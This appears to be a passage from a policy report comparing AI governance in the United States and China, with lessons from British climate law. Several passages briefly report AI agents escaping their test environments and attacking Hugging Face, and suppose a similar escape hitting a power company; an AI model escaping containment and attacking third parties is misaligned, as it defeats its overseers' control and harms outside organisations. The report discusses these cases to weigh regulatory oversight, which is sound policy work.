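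A developer about to finish a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the most sensitive American networks, decides using a classified test of hacking ability. The director consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities may get help using such models to defend themselves.

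The Treasury leads a separate clearinghouse that coordinates finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The budget office looks for grant money, the personnel office expands hiring of security specialists, and the attorney general prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

This division uses each agency's expertise, but it has gaps. The classified test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on making pathogens would not be a covered frontier model. Officials at a hospital regulator may lack the clearance to learn why a model qualified. The scheme is also voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. In practice, companies may feel less free than this suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as, in effect,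 the administration's current approach.

Trump did more to declare AI a priority than to regulate it. An order of 29 September, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026), the change applies to official communications and other non-statutory documents. The order cannot change the wording of statutes, which still use "artificial intelligence".

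On the same day, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, represented by Elon Musk, signed a one-page accord with four layers of safety controls. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

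A few days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All of them already have demanding jobs. The Force has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it resembles a coordinating council with good access to the president.

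It did get dates out of the companies. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists what the six signatories agreed in December:

- By 31 December 2026, each forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

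The accord had no deadlines, so this is the kind of progress that a leader's attention can produce in two months. The companies still face no legal penalty for missing the dates, and nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

Relying on senior people also makes the arrangement fragile. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Krishnan, who shaped the Action Plan, was due to leave the White House at the end of June. The Force was supposed to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but Wiles has since left that post. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as having directed the agencies' AI work for eight months. Britain's AI Taskforce would face a similar problem if Burnham lost interest, although it has its own director general and civil servants.

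### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 bills had cleared committee in Congress by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. The three most serious proposals on frontier AI in early December share a basic design. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

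| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Federal approval | Compliance with federal safety standards |

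The SAFE draft is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of these provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

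The most likely reason for placing oversight in the Commerce Department is that CAISI already tests models there and NIST has long experience of turning vague requirements into measurements. The proposals also share a history. Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte's Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages from June, would have given CAISI a basis in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It grew into the first FRONTIER Act in July. The text of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, proposed federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". This wording reflects Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade, which would apply equally if the regulator were outside the Commerce Department.

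Senators Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department for a mandatory AI testing programme, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's nuclear weapons laboratories and experience with handling secrets would make it a strong choice for testing whether a model could help build a weapon, but it is less obviously suited to deciding how a company should report an accident.

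The Commerce Department has its own conflict of interest, since it promotes American exports and would also have to stop American companies from releasing a product. The July bill made this worse by letting the commerce secretary alone appoint the under secretary who would do that job. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the department's other under secretaries need Senate approval, but attributes the difference to a quirk of drafting. Senate confirmation would give the regulator a little more standing to refuse a request from the secretary.

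Whether any of these powers have much effect could depend on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar scheme, argues that a check before release binds developers only as far as CAISI has the people and tools to keep up. If five developers each released a new model every two months, and a team needed four weeks to test each one, CAISI would have 30 models and 120 weeks of work a year, which would require at least three teams. Because there are so few developers, the Institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. This favours the SAFE draft, provided that Congress pays for the evaluators.

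All three proposals concern developers of frontier models, so they would leave most decisions about the use of AI with the bodies that make them now. The medicines regulator would still approve tools that read medical scans, and banking regulators would still examine lending software. The NSA would presumably keep its classified cyber tests, because commerce officials could not easily match its knowledge of foreign hackers. Somebody would then have to decide what happens if CAISI thought a model safe enough to release and the NSA did not.

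The states have gained most from the drafting. The Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. None of the December proposals overrides stronger state laws. California could therefore keep its own rules and add to them, while a developer might have to satisfy several governments about the same model. Trump had signed an order in December 2025 against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls costly and inconsistent state laws, so he could veto a bill that doesn't override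 them.

Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Who protects shared cryptography

By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the American government that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, described the findings but withheld the methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

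The remedy is to move to those newer standards, but no single agency controls the move. The NSA sets requirements for national security systems. NIST writes the standards for other federal systems, and CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies. Private networks often follow NIST's standards, but neither NIST nor the NSA can order a hospital or an online shop to replace its software.

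Each body acted within its remit. On 2 December, after the companies' disclosures to the government, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). NIST said the next day that it remained confident in its standards, though it was responding to different research, which Anthropic had published on 30 November. Nobody made a decision for private networks, and the two companies brought forward their own move to the first half of 2027.

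According to a New York Times report relayed in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency asked the two companies to pause the research and wanted to restrict further work to a small team coordinating with it. The NSA has no general power to stop a private company from doing mathematical research. In their statement, the companies announced new safeguards and restricted access to the findings, but no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure without slowing research, because a few laboratories in one country cannot expect to keep such discoveries to themselves.

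The NSA is also badly placed to settle this alone, because a weakness in widely used cryptography both helps it read foreign messages and endangers the American networks it defends. The White House has a procedure for several agencies to weigh such interests when the government learns of a flaw in software or hardware. That procedure gives them no power over what a company studies or publishes.

This case passes the shared-cause test more clearly than almost any other in AI policy, since banks, hospitals and ministries have the same weakness and need the same replacement. A central office could set one timetable, which matters because two organisations can use the new standard together only when both have adopted it. If a bank switches in 2027 and its payment processor in 2031, the link between them may rely on the old cryptography until 2031. The National Cyber Director in the White House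 could coordinate the change but cannot bind private networks, so laws that let banking, health and energy regulators enforce the timetable would help more.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This goes further than buying from another supplier, because the designation can also keep Anthropic's products out of systems that other contractors build for the military.

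Two courts then reached different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations, but they leave it unclear when contractors may use Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company requested a new hearing. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

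The Pentagon could decide what to buy, but the president could have overruled it, and Congress could have settled which military uses of AI are lawful. Instead, the Pentagon decided and judges reviewed its decision afterwards. Meanwhile, other parts of the government treated Anthropic as a partner. The company signed the White House accord four days after the appeals ruling, and by December it was briefing officials on cryptography.

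A central office could have noticed this inconsistency and perhaps stopped a contract dispute from affecting the government's access to models for safety testing. It probably could not have resolved the dispute, which was about whether a supplier may limit what the military does, because a White House office would have had good reason to back the Pentagon. The Super Intelligence Force would be a poor mediator in future disputes of this kind, since one of its leaders is the Pentagon's technology chief.

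Clearer defence law would have helped more. If Congress prohibited particular kinds of surveillance or required human control over particular weapons, suppliers would have less need to write those limits into contracts. If Congress instead allowed the military to use purchased models for any lawful purpose, suppliers would know that before they bid. Congress could also specify whether a company's safety restrictions can count as a supply-chain risk, a question the two courts had to address in different ways.

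### The lawsuit over slowing down

A week before the appeals ruling, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders broke antitrust law by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. Executives can publicly express the same opinion without making such an agreement, so the plaintiffs have to show that the companies made one.

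Even a weak claim can make a company's lawyers cautious. If ten million subscribers each proved that a slowdown had cost them $10, the damages would be $100 million, which American antitrust law would triple to $300 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow discussions of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work need not wait for one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Their proposal is much closer to an agreement among competitors than a speech is.

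A court will decide the subscribers' case unless the parties settle or drop it. The Justice Department and the FTC could publish guidance on which safety agreements they would not challenge, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Only Congress can create a full exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance. Their opposition is reasonable, because companies could use the same meeting to discuss safety and to agree on prices.

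A partial precedent comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the federal emergency agency used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under official supervision, with a legal defence against antitrust claims. But that scheme was meant to get more equipment to hospitals, and a court might doubt that the same law covers an agreement to produce less.

Ferguson's several roles make the present arrangement especially awkward. He chairs the FTC and helps lead the Force that collects joint safety commitments from competing companies. Stan reports that he has also opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments. His involvement might produce guidance quickly, but companies may hesitate to discuss safety problems frankly with the official investigating them.

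A central office without legal powers can arrange the meeting and invite the antitrust authorities to observe, but it cannot protect the companies from lawsuits by their customers. The SAFE draft would avoid this problem by having CAISI itself set the limits on growing capabilities. Companies bound by a federal limit would not need to agree on one among themselves, and voters would know which officials to blame if the limit were too strict or too lax.

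## How China combines a national AI programme with rules for particular uses

In August 2025 China's State Council, the national cabinet, told every ministry and provincial government to spread AI through the economy and society under a programme called "AI Plus". Unlike the American federal government, China also has binding rules on AI services, but regulators wrote them for particular uses, and the country still has no general AI law.

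### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council's text, which a research centre at Georgetown University translated as CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), covers six fields:

- science and technology, including AI-driven discovery;
- industry, from factories and farms to finance and law;
- consumption, including AI phones, cars and companion apps;
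- people's livelihoods, meaning work, schooling, health and care;
- governance, including city services, policing and disaster response;
- global cooperation, especially with poorer countries.

The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but it did not define the rate. If officials count residents who own a device, a city where 72 per cent of people have an AI phone would already meet the 2027 target, even if none of its hospitals used AI. If they count firms that have reorganised their work around agents, the target would be extremely hard to meet.

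Ministries and provinces have a broad duty to adapt the programme to their own circumstances and produce "tangible results". The text also lists eight supporting tasks, such as improving models, supplying data and training specialists, but it sets no budget and assigns none of them to a particular ministry. The only agency it names is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, which must coordinate everyone else.

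Ministries soon wrote their own versions. The NDRC and the energy administration issued one for energy, and eight agencies issued another for manufacturing. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* includes a plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to learn from. A plan for schools followed in April 2026. This is mainstreaming on a very large scale, though its main aim is to get people to use AI. It produced detailed ministry plans within eight months, whereas many environmental strategies elsewhere never got beyond general commitments.

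### The five-year plan

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved a new five-year plan in March 2026. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, includes a promise to "fully implement" AI Plus and lists more specific tasks for the same six fields, such as forecasting the output of new energy sources and helping local clinics with diagnosis. The chapters on digital technology leave out the 70 and 90 per cent targets. They mention "exploring pathways towards general AI" in only a single clause and promise only feasibility studies for the very largest computing clusters.

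Outside analysts disagree about how much priority this gives AI. Shortly before the plan was adopted, Arcesati, of the German think tank MERICS, wrote in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Arcesati expected Beijing to make a huge bet on AI, but warned that full commitment did not guarantee success. After the plan came out, a Caixin Global commentary, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the world's 28 smartest language models. The German Marshall Fund, in *China's Next Technology Push*, thinks the government is prioritising wide use over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

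The third reading fits the text best. AI is a cross-cutting priority in the plan, appearing throughout, including in the parts on universities and public services. But the planners mostly treat it as a way to raise productivity and improve services, much as an earlier government might have treated electricity. Little in these chapters looks like preparation for the kind of upheaval that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

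### Who coordinates, and what the public knows about it

Three bodies matter most, but none controls AI policy as a whole. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, reports that they never made this role public. He has heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a working group but cannot confirm it, and nobody outside knows how well the coordination works. Since mid-2023 the commission has signed key AI regulations second, after the lead regulator, which is one visible sign of its influence. It received a public mandate to coordinate AI Plus two years later.

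The Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission works at a higher level. Party leaders revived it in 2023, put Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang in charge and made the science ministry its administrative office. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the commission helps coordinate large state programmes in AI and semiconductors, and picks successful local experiments to spread elsewhere. It seldom writes rules for AI products, and its deliberations are not public.

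Most of the binding rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC also serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, and formerly by Xi himself, so its warnings about AI are likely to reach China's top leaders quickly. Other ministries keep important powers, including the industry ministry over technical standards and the police over network security.

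The Asia Society calls this system "fragmented by design", because overlapping agencies keep one another in check and Xi has avoided giving any single chain of command control over all AI policy. So even a one-party state with a national AI programme divides responsibility for AI among several agencies. The Party can override a ministry more easily than a British cabinet committee can, but someone still has to bring disputes to its leaders.

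### Rules for one use at a time

The CAC and its partner ministries have regulated AI mainly through separate measures, each for a particular kind of service.

| Use | In force since | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users turn off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label realistic generated faces and voices |
| Generative services for the public | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register, if the service could influence public opinion |
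| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file |

A video app might choose clips for its users, let them put their faces into films and offer a chatbot. The first measure covers the choice of clips, the second covers the altered faces and the third covers the chatbot, even if one company runs all three features on the same model. In the EU, the AI Act covers both the altered faces and the chatbot, while a separate law on online services, the Digital Services Act, covers the choice of clips.

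China can regulate AI quickly because the CAC can issue a measure without waiting for the legislature and can reuse tools it developed for social media. The system also has force, since a company generally needs to register a chatbot before releasing it to the public. But Sheehan explains that the CAC originally built its registration and testing to enforce political censorship, or "content security". A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden subjects and still be dangerously good at hacking. In the past two years or so, the CAC and its technical bodies have also begun to address psychological harm, cyberattacks and AI agents.

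The measure on generative services doesn't apply to systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. It therefore usually wouldn't include experimental agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI, although Chinese cybersecurity law would still cover an attack.

China puts some AI rules in the laws of individual sectors. In August 2026 legislators reviewed a draft road traffic law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Technical standards are divided similarly. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 of these standards cover common matters such as data governance and 49 cover particular applications such as smart cities.

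### What became of the comprehensive AI law

In 2023 the State Council's legislative plan included a draft AI law. Two groups of scholars also published drafts, which had no legal effect. The official project then slowed, and later plans referred more vaguely to legislation for AI's "healthy development".

The idea of a comprehensive AI law returned in May 2026, when the State Council announced that it would accelerate such legislation. But the legislature's plan only listed AI among projects for officials to research and draft, with a review "as circumstances permit". On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, again promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, together with separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no national AI law. Chinese bills usually need three readings,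 so a law before spring 2027 looks unlikely.

Three days after Wang spoke, legislators ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China has ratified this agreement but has not yet passed an AI law of its own.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended delaying a general AI law in a Legal Daily interview, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). Zhi argues that small, quick rules have dealt with practical problems, and that separate laws can be more precise because industries use AI so differently. Court cases and local experiments also give legislators evidence for a later general law. These are good reasons to wait before writing detailed duties for hospitals or banks, but they are weaker for general-purpose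 models, which bring the same defect into many industries at once.

Even Zhi wants to move algorithm registration and security assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking law. Dai Xin, of Peking University, told the same newspaper that a general law should set out who decides which AI questions and by what procedure. That would be especially useful in China, because its main coordinator has worked for years without a published role.

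### Adoption first, with safety catching up

Safety is an official aim of AI Plus. The State Council's text calls for monitoring of AI technology, risk warnings and emergency response systems. The five-year plan repeats this and adds risk management throughout a system's life. But while adoption has percentage targets and dates, the emergency system has no deadline, no threshold for using it and no named agency to run it.

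The most detailed official document on extreme risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and China's cybersecurity emergency centre published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. It covers the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of human control, and it introduces a way to grade risks. Developers are not legally required to follow the framework. But Sheehan reports that the standards committee is using the framework's list of risks to plan new technical standards, and has set up a working group on AI safety. If the CAC later makes companies meet those standards before they can register a model, the framework will effectively become binding.

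The Asia Society is less encouraged, because no Chinese agency has both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented abroad as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, is a network of existing organisations. Several of its members test models, but the association doesn't. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but much of the expertise on loss of control is in laboratories and universities outside it. Britain has almost the reverse problem, because its security institute has testers but lacks the power to demand a model.

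Suppose a Chinese developer's agents escaped from a test and attacked a power company. The police could investigate the intrusion, the cybersecurity emergency centre could help the victim, and the CAC could restrict the developer's public services. But none of them is clearly responsible for inspecting the developer's experiments beforehand. China currently treats AI adoption as a national priority and safety as a condition of it, but officials have only begun to turn that condition into tests and duties.

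### Reported adoption and measured benefit

Wang announced in November that China had more than 10,000 advanced-level smart factories, where AI is widely used to inspect products and diagnose faults. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports Wang's statement that these uses have "shown potential" to cut costs and improve efficiency. Wang was describing what AI could achieve, and the number of factories does not measure how much any of them saved. A factory that paid 5 million yuan a year for AI inspection and avoided 3 million yuan of faulty goods would lose 2 million yuan a year but still count as a success for adoption.

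To measure the benefit, officials would have to compare factories that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, and allow for well-managed firms often adopting new technology first. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, told the same newspaper that the main obstacles to large-scale use in manufacturing lie outside the models. Factories need very reliable systems and good data, their production lines differ, and many projects cost too much. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect these obstacles to delay adoption, and a national target does little to remove them.

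Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported figures for the AI industry itself, given in July by an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi. AI-related industries were growing by more than 30 per cent, and China's computing power for AI had reached 2.8 times its level a year earlier. The national computing network could attract 4 trillion yuan of direct investment over the five-year plan. That is 800 billion yuan a year, or almost 0.6 per cent of a 140 trillion yuan economy. A data centre adds to GDP when it is built, even if it later stands half empty, so growth figures could look good for several years before anyone knows whether the investment paid off.

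Central targets also encourage local governments to outdo one another. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the action plan of a huge city in south-western China, copies the six fields in slightly different words. The city promises a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and above 80 per cent by 2027. The State Council had asked local governments to adapt the programme to local conditions, but raising the percentage is an easier way for a city to show enthusiasm, because it can subsidise phones and laptops much faster than it can change how its hospitals work.

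Copying becomes expensive when every province builds the same thing. If each of mainland China's 31 province-level governments built enough computing capacity for 5 per cent of national demand, together they would have enough for 155 per cent, and more than a third of it would be idle. Each project looks modest to the province that approves it, so only someone who adds up all 31 will notice the excess.

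Beijing knows about this danger. Jiang warned against a headlong rush into computing networks, and under the five-year plan, governments are to avoid building too far ahead of demand and "low-efficiency or ineffective investment". These warnings do not show how much money local governments have already wasted. The NDRC can act on them by comparing projects and refusing some, which no single province can do. Its power over investment probably suits it better to this work than to deciding how a doctor in Chongqing should use AI.

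## What happened when governments made climate change a cross-cutting priority

China's AI targets are too recent to show much about whether national targets change what ministries do, but climate policy has a longer record. Britain and the European Union have both spent more than a decade trying to get every part of government to work on climate change. Britain has mainly used a legal limit on emissions, while the EU has relied partly on committing a fixed share of its budget to climate.

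### Three departments in fifteen years

Tony Blair's government first tried to cut emissions without a climate law. It had a voluntary target of a 20 per cent cut by 2010, which Blair personally supported, but by 2003 the country was clearly off track. In *Carbon emissions regulation in the UK*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI regulation, Diski and Collington (2024) say this was partly because the environment department could not persuade the ministries for transport, industry and buildings to act.

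In October 2008 the UK government created a Department of Energy and Climate Change, as the Centre for Public Impact's *Green legislation* recounts. According to an article from the University of Sussex, the new department lacked the authority to get other departments to work on emissions. The old department had the same problem.

Theresa May merged the Department of Energy and Climate Change into the business department in July 2016, for reasons that had little to do with the climate. She had just created two departments to deal with Brexit and trade, and Dunton, a journalist, reports that officials thought a merger was necessary because the law allows only 21 secretaries of state. Greg Clark, the first to run the merged department, told the Institute for Government that it "felt like two organisations" and was split between separate buildings. The merged department had six secretaries of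 state in under seven years. Clark served for almost half that time, so the other five averaged less than nine months each.

People disagree about whether the merger hurt climate policy. During the Brexit negotiations, an official estimated that energy took up only a tenth of the secretary of state's time, according to Civil Service World's *How can the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero learn*. But the Sussex article argues that energy and climate policy gained wider influence by joining a larger ministry. Both could be true, since a weak department can give a subject its full attention and still fail to influence anyone else.

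In February 2023 Rishi Sunak gave energy and climate a department of their own again. The National Audit Office's *Departmental Overview 2022-23* (2024) shows that the biggest spender among the department's 14 public bodies is the one that cleans up old nuclear sites, so the department's budget is a poor measure of how much it spends on cutting emissions. The Conversation's *How climate change could fare in the UK's new department* expressed doubt that a redesign would get other ministries more involved, and quoted Ed Davey, a former climate secretary, as saying that such changes are "only as good as the political will that lies behind them".

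### A limit that parliament sets twelve years ahead

The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008, with only five MPs voting against it. It required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 80 per cent below their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 parliament raised this to net zero, which means that Britain must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan (2018), in *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act*, describe how the Act turns the distant target into regular work:

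1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts with its own staff, recommends a carbon budget, which is a limit on the country's total emissions over five years.
2. The government proposes a budget about 12 years before the period starts, and parliament votes on it.
3. Ministers must publish plans for staying within the budget.
4. The committee reports to parliament on progress every year, and the government has to reply.

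The committee cannot give a ministry orders. Smeeton points out in *Analysis* that ministers may propose a higher or lower budget than the committee recommends. While the bill was going through parliament, the Conservatives wanted the committee to set the targets itself. They also wanted yearly limits, because they feared that five-year ones would let each government leave its failures to the next. But with a five-year limit, one cold winter cannot put the country in breach.

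The government kept to the Act's timetable during a political crisis in 2026. On 2 June Miliband (2026), then the energy secretary, proposed a carbon budget of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042. That is 107 million tonnes a year, about 87 per cent below the 1990 level. Emissions in 2025 were 407 million tonnes. Keir Starmer had just resigned as prime minister when MPs voted on 24 June, but the government still had to seek parliament's approval for the budget, and it won by 329 votes to 93. The committee published its annual report the same day.

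The Act also worked without a climate department. Parliament adopted the net zero target in 2019 and the sixth carbon budget in 2021, when climate policy belonged to a business ministry that had many other problems to handle. This is good evidence that the yearly routine did not depend on which department was responsible for climate policy, although it still needed officials to prepare the plans.

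### How long the consensus lasted

Five MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008, and 93 voted against the new carbon budget in 2026. Every Conservative and Reform UK MP who took part in the 2026 vote opposed the budget (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The day before, the House of Lords had voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret about higher energy prices and deindustrialisation (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026), but this did not block the budget.

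Fankhauser and colleagues listed the survival of cross-party agreement among the Act's four main achievements. Eight years later, the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee concluded in *Zero sum game* (2026) that the consensus "has broken down", and blamed a jump in gas prices and pressure on household budgets. According to Ward's *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (2025), the Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act if they won the next election. One of their MPs put a repeal motion on the Commons agenda for 2 September 2026.

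A statute therefore cannot stop a hostile majority from abandoning a priority, but it does force that majority to win a public vote first. Burnham's cabinet committee on AI has less protection than that.

### What the Act did to ministries

Fankhauser and colleagues interviewed 33 people, including civil servants, politicians and business representatives. They found that the Act had improved political debate because the committee's reports gave everyone the same evidence. Its effect on ministries was less consistent. The Act came up in decisions about airports, shale gas and flooding, but it was less clear whether it had materially changed them. Investors also noticed that the Act fixed the targets but not the policies. A company planning a wind farm could look up the national emissions limit for 2030 and still not know what price it would get for its electricity.

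A later peer-reviewed article, *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), reports that interviewees thought the Act had made policy better informed and more forward-looking, but disagreed about whether it prevented backsliding.

These are opinions, mostly from people who had worked on climate policy, and a foundation that promotes climate action paid for the 2018 evaluation. Such people are likely to give the Act too much credit, so their complaints about uneven commitment deserve more weight than their praise. Dudley (2024), a doctoral thesis that examined 700 of the committee's recommendations, notes that very little is known about how much such bodies influence policy.

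The Act set a date for each carbon budget but no firm date for the plan to meet it, the stage when ministries have to act. Fankhauser and colleagues wanted parliament to add a firm date for the plan.

A British example from 2026 shows that a legal target can get ministers to produce a plan that meets it on paper, but does not ensure that the plan will work. Britain has promised under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68 per cent by 2030, but no British law obliges ministers to keep that promise. The sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037, is law. The government's current plan misses the 2030 promise but meets the carbon budget. However, the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) judges that the plan meets the budget largely through measures that carry significant risks or that ministers have not worked out properly, such as a steep increase in machines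 that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

### How much of the fall in emissions the Act explains

British emissions are now 50 per cent below their 1990 level. The country met its first three carbon budgets and is well on the way to meeting the fourth. It would be wrong to credit the Act with all of this, because several other things were pushing emissions down:

- **Gas:** newly privatised electricity companies began switching from coal to gas in the 1990s, long before the Act.
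- **Industry:** Britain had 8.6 million production workers in 1970 and only 3.9 million by 2002. Closures still matter. Industrial emissions fell by 5.4 million tonnes in 2025, and iron and steel accounted for 3.2 million of that after the Port Talbot blast furnaces shut, according to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026).
- **European rules:** until 2021 British power stations and factories had to hold permits for their emissions under an EU trading system.
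- **Technology and prices:** wind and solar power became much cheaper worldwide, and expensive energy has probably led people to heat their homes less.

The carbon budgets were probably not the main reason emissions fell in the early years. The third budget, for 2018 to 2022, required a cut of about 37 per cent from 1990 levels, and Diski and Collington put the actual fall by 2022 at 46 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first covers all five years and the second only 2022, but the size of the gap suggests that the budget was too loose to have caused most of the fall.

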